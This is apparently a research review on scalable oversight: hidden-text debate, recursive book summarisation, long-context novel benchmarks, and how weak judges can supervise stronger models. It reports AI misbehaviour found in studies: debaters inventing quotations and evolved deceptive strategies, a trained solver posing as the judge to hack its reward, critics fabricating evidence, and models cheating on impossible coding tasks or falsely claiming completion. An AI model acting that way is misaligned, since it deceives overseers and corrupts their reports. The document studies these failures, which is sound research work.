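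Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, evolved debating strategies without changing the models. They started with 35 short instructions in seven styles, such as logic, flattery and deception; one deceptive instruction was simply "You lie". In each of 20 generations, they tested the instructions against each other in debates about QuALITY stories, dropped the weaker half of most styles, and had a model write variations on the rest. One version of the experiment rewarded strategies for persuading the judge, and the other rewarded pairs of strategies for leading the judge to the correct answer.

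The researchers wanted to know which kind of reward produces strategies that also work on new questions. They report that the gap between training and test accuracy was up to 13.94 points smaller when they rewarded persuasion than when they rewarded truth. That figure comes from the smallest of three models, with three training questions and three test questions. With 100 of each, the persuasion reward had an advantage of 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 points for the largest, but the truth reward did better by 1.6 points for the medium-sized model.

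The experiment is weaker evidence about supervision than Khan's. The prompts don't mention any check on quotations, so a debater could invent a passage and the judge would have no way to tell. In a run with the smallest model, deceptive strategies had overtaken logical ones by the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues also don't report how well the judge does with no text or with the whole text.

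They did find that higher-rated strategies led the judge to the correct answer more often, with a correlation of 0.89 in one run. But that run included a style they had bred to be bad, which probably made the correlation stronger than it would be among serious strategies.

### What the judge has to be able to do

GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of Khan's questions correctly when it had the story, 17 points more than when it judged a debate. Anyone free to hand over the story would do that instead of holding a debate, so hidden-passage debate is useless as a capability test, which it was never meant to be. It measures how well evidence passes from interested parties to someone who could have understood all of it. Jurors in an ordinary criminal trial are in a similar position, since they would have had little trouble understanding the events if they had been there.

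The debaters do the hard part of reading comprehension, which is searching thousands of words for the few that matter. The judge then reads at most 900 words, mostly short quotations and claims about them. Harder questions would make the debaters' work harder but might barely change the judge's. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a judge could evaluate an argument too difficult for it to follow.

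The design also has both debaters read the whole story rather than dividing it among workers, and in Khan's experiments the judge evaluates the entire transcript. The original 2018 proposal for debate was closer to factored cognition, because debaters would narrow their disagreement until the judge had to settle only one small part. Khan and colleagues point out this difference. Their results show that a judge can use a short transcript about a long text, but they can't show that checking one small step is enough.

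Dan Valentine, one of the researchers on Khan's team, defended the use of hidden text after a reader objected that it was a narrow test. The team had first tried debates in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, but these didn't improve on the judge's own answers. Valentine thought the judges were too weak, or that debaters no more capable than the judge had little to add. The team had spent only a few weeks on this, so he didn't consider the failure strong evidence against debate. Hiding the text gave researchers something they could study with the models they had.

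Besides being convenient, hiding the story lets the experimenter set the gap between judge and debaters precisely and test the same judge with and without the story. Both are much harder when the gap is one of skill. The gap remains as models improve, as long as the judge doesn't remember the story from training. One debater always argues for the wrong answer, so the judge has an error to catch even when both debaters understand the story perfectly.

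Real supervisors also sometimes lack information. An AI system may base an answer on far more documents than anyone could read, so it matters whether a person can reach the right conclusion from a few extracts that the system has an incentive to choose selectively. For this reason, Michael and colleagues found it promising that judges could do so well after seeing 3.5% of a story.

The verified quotations are harder to carry over. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues doubt that supervisors of very capable AI would have a tool for verifying quotations. Whether they would have one probably depends on the task. A program can easily check a quotation from a contract or a medical record, but there is no quotation to check when a model relies on knowledge from its training or on a long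 chain of reasoning.

Valentine agreed that debates without hidden information would eventually be the better test. He wanted GPT-5, once it existed, to debate in front of GPT-4 on tasks where GPT-5 was much better. If GPT-4 learned nothing from the debates, he would count that as evidence against debate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* is a more recent attempt at this kind of test, using code and logic problems.

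## Novel-length texts as a replacement

If short stories are now too easy for models, an obvious replacement is a longer story. A novel of 250,000 tokens is about fifty times as long as an average QuALITY text. In 2021, no model could have processed it without dividing it into parts. Whether a novel still requires decomposition depends on what makes it difficult.

### What length adds

A novel-length text may exceed a model's context window. If it does, the model cannot read the whole text at once, so someone has to divide it or choose which parts to read.

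A model may also process a text unreliably even when the text fits in its context window. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) gives this as a reason for testing long inputs rigorously. Dividing the text can help, but the benefit shrinks as models improve.

Finally, a question may need evidence from many scattered places, which makes the text harder to divide. Long texts have more room for such questions, but short ones can have them too.

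A short story can be much harder to divide among workers than a novel fifty times as long. Suppose that one paragraph in chapter 40 of a 250,000-token novel names the ship on which the heroine sails to Brazil. If each worker can read at most 8,000 tokens, covering the novel takes 32 workers. Thirty-one report that they found nothing, one reports the name, and combining the reports takes no judgement. For a 5,000-token story about two sisters clearing out their father's house, the question might be when the elder stops trusting the younger. No single sentence gives the answer. The elder sister pauses before replying on one page, counts the spoons on another and keeps the key on a third. If five workers split the story, each sees at most one of these gestures, which seems ordinary on its own, and has no reason to report it.

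A document's length and the type of question asked about it are separate factors, so comparing scores on long and short documents can mislead. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) notes this problem in LongBench v2, a popular set of questions about real documents that does not control length and difficulty independently.

### Summarising books through a small window

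The best-known experiment in which the limit was real is by Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. The team, at OpenAI, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, although it could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. The procedure was as follows:

1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees as many summaries of earlier passages as will fit.
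3. The model takes 10 to 13 of these summaries together and summarises them.
4. It keeps combining summaries, up to eight at a time, until only one is left. This usually takes four levels in total.

People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which was either a passage or a set of summaries from the level below, so they never had to read the whole book. Reading a book took over 12 hours on average and summarising it took another hour, together more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. In the time needed for 100,000 small tasks, people could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

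The team tested this on 40 popular books from 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

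Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than summaries at any single step because they accumulated mistakes from every level. For example, if each level keeps an important detail 90% of the time, the detail survives all four levels only 66% of the time. The model also often confused characters with each other. When it saw only a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, it reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about missing love or resentment that builds up through details too small to include in any chapter summary, which is the same problem as with the two sisters.

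Supervision also got harder higher up the tree. When the lower summaries were incoherent, people agreed less about which higher summary was better. Training on all levels gave no better results than training on the first few steps, and the last model trained on the full tree was worse than the previous one, for reasons the team couldn't explain.

The books in the training set averaged over 100,000 words, roughly 65 times what fit in GPT-3's context window, so Wu and colleagues had to divide them. The small window also affected supervision. They would have liked people and models to consult the original text when the summaries were confusing, but the models couldn't hold enough of it.

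A book of that length now takes up about an eighth of a one-million-token context window. Anyone repeating the experiment with a current model would have to prevent the model from reading the book, and mistakes like the marriage proposal would then come mainly from that restriction. People still need 12 hours to read a book.

### Reading a novel or searching it

Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, compared reading with searching on 1,124 questions about 103 novels. The English novels average over 250,000 tokens and the Chinese ones over 320,000. Each model answered in three ways. In simple retrieval, it received the three passages of 512 tokens that best matched the question. In agentic retrieval, it could search up to eight times, choosing its own search terms. In the third, it received the entire novel. The scores are percentages:

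| Model | Window (tokens) | Simple retrieval | Agentic retrieval | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000,000 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,000,000 | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 200,000 | 47.6 | 64.8 | 13.9 |

Claude Opus 4 did badly with whole novels because most of them didn't fit in its context window, and Du and colleagues counted those questions as failures. Searching the novels instead raised its score by 51 points. Claude models with a window of one million tokens can hold every novel in the set, so searching would no longer have that advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19 points higher when it read the novel than when it searched it, and its accuracy stayed about the same as the novels got longer.

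With simple retrieval, most models correctly answered nearly half of the questions from three passages totaling 1,536 tokens, or about 0.6% of a 250,000-token novel. Without any text, no model got more than 11.7% right. So a large share of these questions seem to be like the one about the ship, with an answer in one or two places.

Even with eight searches, though, a model reads at most 5% of a typical novel, and the rest goes unread. The results show that a good enough model does better by reading the whole text than by searching it, but a team of readers that together covered every page might have outperformed both approaches.

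### Does reading get worse with length?

*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of seven models from 2025 kept a stable understanding of novels beyond 64,000 tokens. The study used 40 novels, ten in each of four length ranges. The models had to summarise the plot, give each character's last known location and estimate how much time passes in the story.

The team had no human answers to compare these with. Instead, they had each model do the same tasks one chapter at a time, combined the results, and measured how closely its answers for the whole novel matched them. The scores run from 0 to 1:

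| Model and task | Under 32,000 tokens | 32,000–64,000 | 64,000–128,000 | Over 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plot summary | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1, characters' locations | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1, time elapsed | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3, plot summary | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B, plot summary | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.16 | – |

The general conclusion is too strong for GPT-4.1's summaries, which didn't get worse at all. Its scores for characters' locations were low even for the shortest novels, so length can't be the main problem there. DeepSeek V3's collapse on the longest novels may simply mean that they didn't fit in its context window. Hamilton and colleagues list the window as one million tokens, but Du and colleagues list 128,000 for a version from about the same time.

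The scoring is a bigger problem for studying decomposition because it treats the chapter-by-chapter reading as correct. If a model given the whole novel correctly answers that a character's reported death was a lie, and the chapter-by-chapter version misses this, the better answer loses marks. The benchmark can therefore detect that the two readings disagree, but it can't determine which is right.

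Fiction.liveBench isolates length better because it asks the same questions about shorter and longer versions of each story. According to Epoch AI, it has 36 questions about 30 stories from a website for amateur writers. The versions range from one cut almost as short as possible to the original, and all of them keep the details needed to answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* reports that o3 scored 100% with versions of 128,000 tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. With so few questions, o3's true accuracy could be as low as 92%, but even then decomposition could improve it only a little. The article also notes that Gemini was tested only up to 192,000 tokens, far below its advertised maximum.

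The most recent of these benchmarks, *LongNovel* (2026), asks models whether a summary of part of a novel contains errors. Half of the summaries do, so guessing would score 50%. These are the percentages for three of the models:

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.2 chat | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
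| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |

*LongNovel* reports a general decline with length, but DeepSeek-v4-flash, the newest model in the comparison, shows none. Each of the two longest settings has only 100 summaries, so with margins of error of 7 to 9 points, even Claude's drop could be due to chance. All three models miss a fair number of errors at 16,000 tokens, which suggests that checking a summary is hard in itself.

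The same experiment includes a form of decomposition. A program split each summary into short segments and matched each one with a stretch of the novel. The model checked the segments separately, and a summary passed only if every segment did. This made little difference to GPT-5.2, which went from 81% to 83% at 64,000 tokens and from 74% to 75% at 100,000. DeepSeek-V3, an older model, fell from 68% to 51% at the shorter length and from 67% to 50% at the longer. The researchers think its mistakes on individual segments added up. If a model wrongly rejects 2% of accurate segments, a flawless summary of 50 segments has a 36% chance of passing.

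### Questions that need the whole text

In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) tried to write questions that nobody could answer from a few passages. A model reads an invented account of a character's life before the novel begins and decides whether it is consistent with the book. In one account, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, studies an Indian medical text in Goa and later becomes an expert on poisons. The annotators marked this as a contradiction, partly because Faria never shows this expertise in the novel. A reader can confirm that absence, like the claim that nobody robs Dennis Brooke, only by checking every page.

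In all, there are 795 accounts for 40 characters in 13 books, and 88% of them require evidence from more than one part of the book. People scored 81.7 on a sample of 100, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1 on the full set. (Guessing would score about 50.)

But Gemini got that score without any text, using only what it had memorized of the books. When it received 20,000 tokens of retrieved passages, its score fell to 60.7. Yu and colleagues never gave any model a whole novel, so the 17-point gap between Gemini and people doesn't show how well a model can read one. Their check of the models' reasoning is more relevant to supervision. On the sample that people also answered, Gemini answered correctly about 69% of the time but gave valid reasons only 43% of the time. For people, the figures were 82% and 79%.

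For texts that still exceed the window, researchers have had to look beyond novels. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CorpusQA*, built collections of financial reports and other documents of up to about ten million tokens. One question asks which companies' basic earnings per share are higher than their diluted earnings. The table shows how accurately Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 329 questions at each size, using three methods:

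| Average collection (tokens) | Whole collection at once | Chunk by chunk, with a running memory | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92,500 | 80.2% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| 905,000 | 50.7% | 45.0% | 17.4% |
| 3.71 million | Doesn't fit | 22.1% | 2.4% |
| 7.84 million | Doesn't fit | 11.1% | 1.2% |

Reading everything at once was clearly best for the smallest collections. At 905,000 tokens, its lead over reading in chunks could be due to chance, and the model's accuracy had dropped by 30 points. With larger collections, reading in chunks was much better than retrieval but still got most answers wrong.

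The questions may be easy to divide despite those low scores. Each worker could list the qualifying companies in its own reports, and a program could join the lists. The chunk-by-chunk method instead compresses everything into a short memory, as MemAgent does, and Lu and colleagues didn't train Gemini to use it. A better plan might score far higher, so this is one of the few current tests in which decomposition could still greatly raise capability.

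### The price of length

Three to five people checked each QuALITY text, and each needed only about half an hour to read it. For a book that takes 12 hours to read, the same checks would require 36 to 60 hours of reading. A team can spread that reading time over many questions per book, though Wu and colleagues found it hard to get people to write several distinct summaries of the same book.

Running models on novels also costs more. Judging by SagaScale's breakdown of questions by length, one pass through it with the whole novel supplied for each question takes at least 278 million tokens. QuALITY's test set takes about 11 million, though it has nearly twice as many questions. Human reading is still the larger obstacle. Hamilton and colleagues spent about $600 on computing for all seven models, while the reading for Wu and colleagues' 40-book evaluation must have taken over 960 hours.

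Researchers have tried several ways to avoid paying people to read whole novels, each with its own drawback:

| Work | Source of the correct answers | Protection against memory | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Two people read each book | Books newer than the training data | Over 12 hours of reading per person |
| Du and colleagues | A model writes questions from online plot summaries and passages from the novel | Drop any question that one of four models can answer without the book | The answers are already online |
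| Hamilton and colleagues | The model's own answers for each chapter | Test with only the title and author | No independent right answer |
| Yu and colleagues | Annotators who already know the book well | Newly invented accounts | About ten minutes per answer, and some are debatable |
| *LongNovel* | People summarise chapters, and models combine the summaries and plant errors | Newly written errors | No one has to read the whole text at once |
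| Lu and colleagues | A program calculates answers from extracted data | Calculations over many documents | Works for figures, not for fiction |

Du and colleagues' method is the cheapest way to get questions about fiction, and the quality is decent, with 95 of 100 questions fully correct in a manual check. But the plot summaries probably steer the questions towards events that a summary would mention. The method also keeps only answers that a model with web search could confirm. It dropped more than nine-tenths of the 11,584 initial questions, mostly because at least one of four models from 2025 could answer them from memory. Newer models may remember more, so they could score higher on the remaining questions without reading any better.

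### How long novels will stay hard

Novels no longer exceed the largest context windows. Every book in SagaScale has fewer than a million tokens. An experimenter who needs a text longer than the window has to use collections of documents, such as the longest inputs in LongBench v2. These reach about two million words, according to *You don't need long context* (2026), or roughly 2.7 million tokens. Some advertised windows are already longer than that, although Meta's ten-million-token model from 2025 did not perform well on long texts.

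Unreliable reading probably won't keep novels hard for much longer either. Nearly all the models in these comparisons are from 2025, and the best already read some novel-length texts without much loss. NoCha, a 2024 benchmark of true and false claims about recent novels, was difficult when it appeared, but Yu and colleagues reported in 2025 that models had largely mastered its public questions. Some of that improvement may have come from memorization, since newer models had more chance to see the books in training. Ordinary questions about novels are probably already easy for the strongest models of late 2026. Questions like the one about the two sisters may stay hard for longer, but their difficulty has little to do with length, and dividing the text would probably make them harder.

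Lengthening the texts whenever context windows grow would mostly measure the windows. Dividing a novel among the same workers would seem to help one year and hurt the next, only because the single reader had improved. An experimenter could instead compare the workers with a single model given a shortened version that contains all the relevant details, as in Fiction.liveBench. This comparison would show how much is lost by dividing the text, regardless of window size.

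If the experimenter also caps each model's context, a novel has the advantage of allowing a test with many workers in which each one still reads a substantial passage and can explain what it found. With 32 workers and a cap of 8,000 tokens, whoever combines the reports has room for 250 tokens from each worker. Splitting a 5,000-token story among 32 workers would require a cap of about 160 tokens, which leaves five tokens per report, hardly enough for a sentence.

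Texts don't have to keep getting longer to exceed what a human supervisor can read, because human reading speed hasn't increased since 2021. A judge with one hour can read only a small part of a novel, however large the model's context window is. An experimenter can therefore test whether summaries, quotations or smaller checks help the judge without restricting the model, but someone still has to spend 12 hours reading the novel to find out whether the judge was right.

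## What restricted experiments can say about superhuman tasks

Researchers who keep a judge from reading a story are seldom interested in the story. They want to know whether people could supervise an AI system at work on problems beyond human ability. To get from one to the other, they need three assumptions:

- A judge who can't read the story is in much the same position as a person facing a superhuman task.
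- A method's success depends on how far the judge is behind the helper, and not on why.
- A method that works when the judge is a little behind will also work when the judge is far behind.

None of these is obviously true. Several experiments from 2026 bear on them more directly than the story experiments could, because their judges could see everything.

### A missing passage and a missing skill

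One way to tell an information gap from an ability gap is to give the judge everything the helper has. Khan's model judge did well once it had the stories, so most of its trouble had come from missing text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how to transform a grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of them and the weaker Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%. Both models saw the whole puzzle, so missing information can't explain the difference.

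A verified quotation can give a judge missing information, because the judge understands it at once. A line quoted from an advanced proof does little to help someone who lacks the training to understand it.

Sometimes the helper has nothing to quote. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a debater that has to guess the next word of an incomplete document. The debater may guess well by combining many faint patterns that it can't put into words. If a less likely word is easier to defend, debate rewards the debater for choosing it.

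A judge that can't see the story also keeps its full reasoning ability, so it can draw conclusions even from the lack of a quotation. A person listening to an argument about unfamiliar physics may not know what evidence to expect, so they can infer little from its absence.

The experimenter, too, starts with knowledge that a real supervisor would lack. Careful readers had already answered Khan's questions correctly, so people can almost certainly follow some line of reasoning from the text to the answer. With an unsolved scientific problem, nobody knows in advance whether the solution breaks into steps that a person can check, or whether the question has a definite answer. The answer key also lets an experimenter adjust the number of rounds or the length of the arguments until the method works, while a supervisor without a key might never learn that the settings were wrong.

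### The case for starting with information gaps

Ansh Radhakrishnan, who worked on question decomposition and Anthropic's 2023 debate experiments, agreed that ability gaps are probably closer to what supervisors will eventually face. But he thought that information gaps plausibly involve similar dynamics, and that experiments on them were more likely to work with the models of the time.

A judge who hasn't read the story and a judge of a superhuman task both have to decide whom to believe, and a helper who wants to win chooses what to show them. If selective quotations fool a judge who could have understood the whole story, a judge who can't follow the subject is unlikely to do better.

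The strength of the analogy also depends on what the judge finds difficult. Many people who could never find a bug in a large program can recognise it once someone gives them an input that makes the program fail. They have trouble finding the mistake, just as a hurried reader has trouble finding the right paragraph. The analogy is much weaker for someone who couldn't follow an explanation of the bug, because nothing in a hidden-story experiment is hard to follow.

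Dan Valentine wanted to move to debates with nothing hidden once models allowed it, and Elasky and colleagues have since run some.

### Debate with nothing hidden

In these experiments, a stronger model solved a problem and defended its answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its own view, so neither copy had to defend a position it thought was false. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge was also given only the solver's defense. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 grid puzzles.

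The score was an average of how well the judge identified correct answers and how well it identified wrong ones, which means that a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. The last column shows how much the critic added:

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Solver's accuracy alone | Judge's accuracy alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
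| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |

The size of the gap can't be all that matters. In both of the top two rows, the solver is about nine points ahead of the judge, but debate helped one judge a good deal and the other hardly at all. (The 14-point gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, but it remains significant.) Qwen3-4B was further behind its solver than either of those judges and gained nothing.

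Elasky and colleagues found that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a different skill from solving the problem. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at this, and Qwen3-4B's critic was only 0.7 points better. The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. With one, it did so in only 16–31%, and mostly summarised what each side had claimed. The three judges that benefited from debate kept checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts with a critic.

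This explanation is a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs of models. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Both may also partly reflect how capable the models were overall.

Even where debate worked, the judge scored within three points of the critic. The judge had learned to use the critic's verdict but could seldom improve on it. If both the solver and the critic missed a mistake, the judge would probably miss it too.

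The critics could also offer evidence that the judge could check. On code, a critic could supply an input for which the program gives the wrong output, and on the puzzles it could point to a square that didn't fit the proposed rule. As with a verified quotation, a judge can test this evidence without being able to find it. So the experiment is good evidence about judges who have trouble finding mistakes, but much weaker evidence about judges who wouldn't recognise a mistake when they saw it.

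### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific developments outside their expertise. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again, with instructions not to look anything up. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for research and then gave up on the idea. The debater on the false side argued that nobody can ban an aircraft that doesn't exist, while its opponent pointed out that Concorde entered service in 1976.

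The researchers also used several models as judges. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was Gemma's decline. People who heard from a single consultant instead of two debaters didn't improve (51% before and 49% after).

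The 16-point gain for people is probably an overestimate. They began below the 50% expected from guessing, and if some of those answers were unlucky guesses, guessing again would have been enough to raise the score. The final 57.6% is also within sampling error of chance, because the percentages imply only about 92 people. But accuracy also rose in two other groups, by 11 and 4 points, after they read debates and before they discussed them with others. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is hard to attribute to luck.

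This may not have been an ability gap. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were simple in structure and difficult only because the topics were unfamiliar. Someone who knows about Concorde can easily answer the question about supersonic airliners. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why most models gained so little, since they already had most of the facts.

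On this reading, the participants were in a similar position to Khan's human judges, except that they had no verified quotations and either debater could invent facts. Khan's judges reached 88%. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to verification, but a judge who can't check any of the facts would probably do worse.

The team also tried to create model judges with mistaken beliefs, mainly by prompting them to hold one. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The prompt also asked the models to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so their scores may depend partly on how they balanced two conflicting instructions, which a person with a real misconception wouldn't have to do.

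### Limiting what a judge can think

An experimenter can also leave the material in view and restrict the judge's reasoning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, who also led the 2024 comparison of nine tasks, Janzer and colleagues, does this in one part of a larger experiment on training. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, provided the reward by judging whether each final answer was right. The researchers didn't train this judge, and they placed no special restrictions on it in the main experiment.

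When the judge saw only the solutions, the solver learned to win the judge's approval with incorrect solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

The researchers then added a critic, another copy of the model being trained, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the correct answers produced 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because a supervisor with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

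For the restricted version, the team turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and told it to answer in fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself. A single critique protected this judge less well than the ordinary one. Letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy almost to the level the ordinary judge had reached with one critique, although the same reply had made no difference to the ordinary judge. Extra rounds of argument may therefore help more when judges can't work out the answer alone. If so, one or two rounds may have been enough on QuALITY because the judges understood everything they read.

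The critics behaved worse in front of the restricted judge, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. The judge often believed them. Even with the ordinary judge, critics without a word limit won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think a model trained by debate will exploit its judge unless something restricts the players, though a short critique leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

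Restricting a judge's reasoning probably imitates an ability gap better than hiding pages does, since no missing text would solve the problem. It still differs from supervising a more knowledgeable system because the judge keeps the mathematics it learned in training. Some of the judge's trouble may also come from having to answer in an unfamiliar way.

A further experiment, in which the team gave critics the true verdicts during training, shows why an ability gap can be harder to close. The critics learned to classify solutions accurately when that was their only task, but they progressed slowly when they had to convince the judge of the true verdict. They had no sentence that would settle the question, whereas a debater who knows the right answer about a story can usually send the judge one.

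### From a small gap to a large one

All of these gaps are small. The judge in the mathematics experiment could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the model it supervised ended training at roughly 75%. A superhuman system might solve problems that no human supervisor could solve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Engels and others tested oversight methods in four games. Every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best at intermediate gaps, although they never varied the gap directly.

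Easy-to-hard generalisation is an attempt to get round the problem. Developers train a model on tasks that people can mark and hope that it will also be accurate on harder ones. In unsupervised elicitation, they use no correct answers and look for a pattern in the model's outputs or internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have tested both methods on datasets that make them look better than they are.

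They tested what happens in less convenient conditions:

- Something more noticeable than the truth. The team took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems and added a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution did less harm, and a change of tense did hardly any.
- Very few examples of one kind. The methods had to rank malicious computer commands above safe ones after seeing commands that were at least 99% safe. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, no method that learned from these commands scored above 0.75. A method trained on a separate set of easy questions reached 0.87 with a larger model but only 0.67 with a smaller one.
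- Questions with no correct answer. When the team mixed statements of political values with the mathematics, every method was about as confident on the political statements as on the mathematics.

Combining methods helped in some cases but didn't reliably solve any of the three problems. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which are old and answered without reasoning first, so stronger models might do better.

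Hidden-story debates have the same conveniences as the older datasets. The experimenter offers two answers, one of which is always correct, and each is equally likely to be the correct one. Someone supervising a superhuman system wouldn't know any of this about its answers. Canavan and colleagues also point out that a failure could go unnoticed, because people want these methods for cases where they have no answers to check against.

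Another response is to avoid large gaps. People could oversee a slightly stronger system, use it to help oversee one slightly stronger still, and so on. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan like this for AI safety research, in which each generation of AI systems would help estimate the risk that the next is secretly pursuing its own goals. The paper considers what could go wrong even without deliberate sabotage.

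They worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training a system to win human approval on such a task removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes, but here an overconfident assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Models may also behave differently as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of cases. No QuALITY question is impossible, so a test on stories would not reveal this behaviour.

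Decomposition could make the judgements easier, but some of the pieces would still require judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. Combining the pieces is also difficult. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. AI systems that share the same training are especially likely to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that current oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to account for such shared errors when they combine the answers to subtasks.

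### A proof in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that he released only a four-page note and computer code, without a mathematical paper. The code is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

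The proof consists of 175,187 modules averaging just under 100 lines each. Nobody could read that much in a day, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that every module compiled without errors on the day of release. Lean's kernel, which checks each step against fixed logical rules, rejected none of them. Two independently written kernels also accepted the full proof, one in less than 28 minutes.

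People still had to judge whether the code proved the right statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result the next day. Experts had already checked that the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, matches what mathematicians mean by it. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. People therefore had to understand only the statement and the definitions behind it, rather than all 17 million lines.

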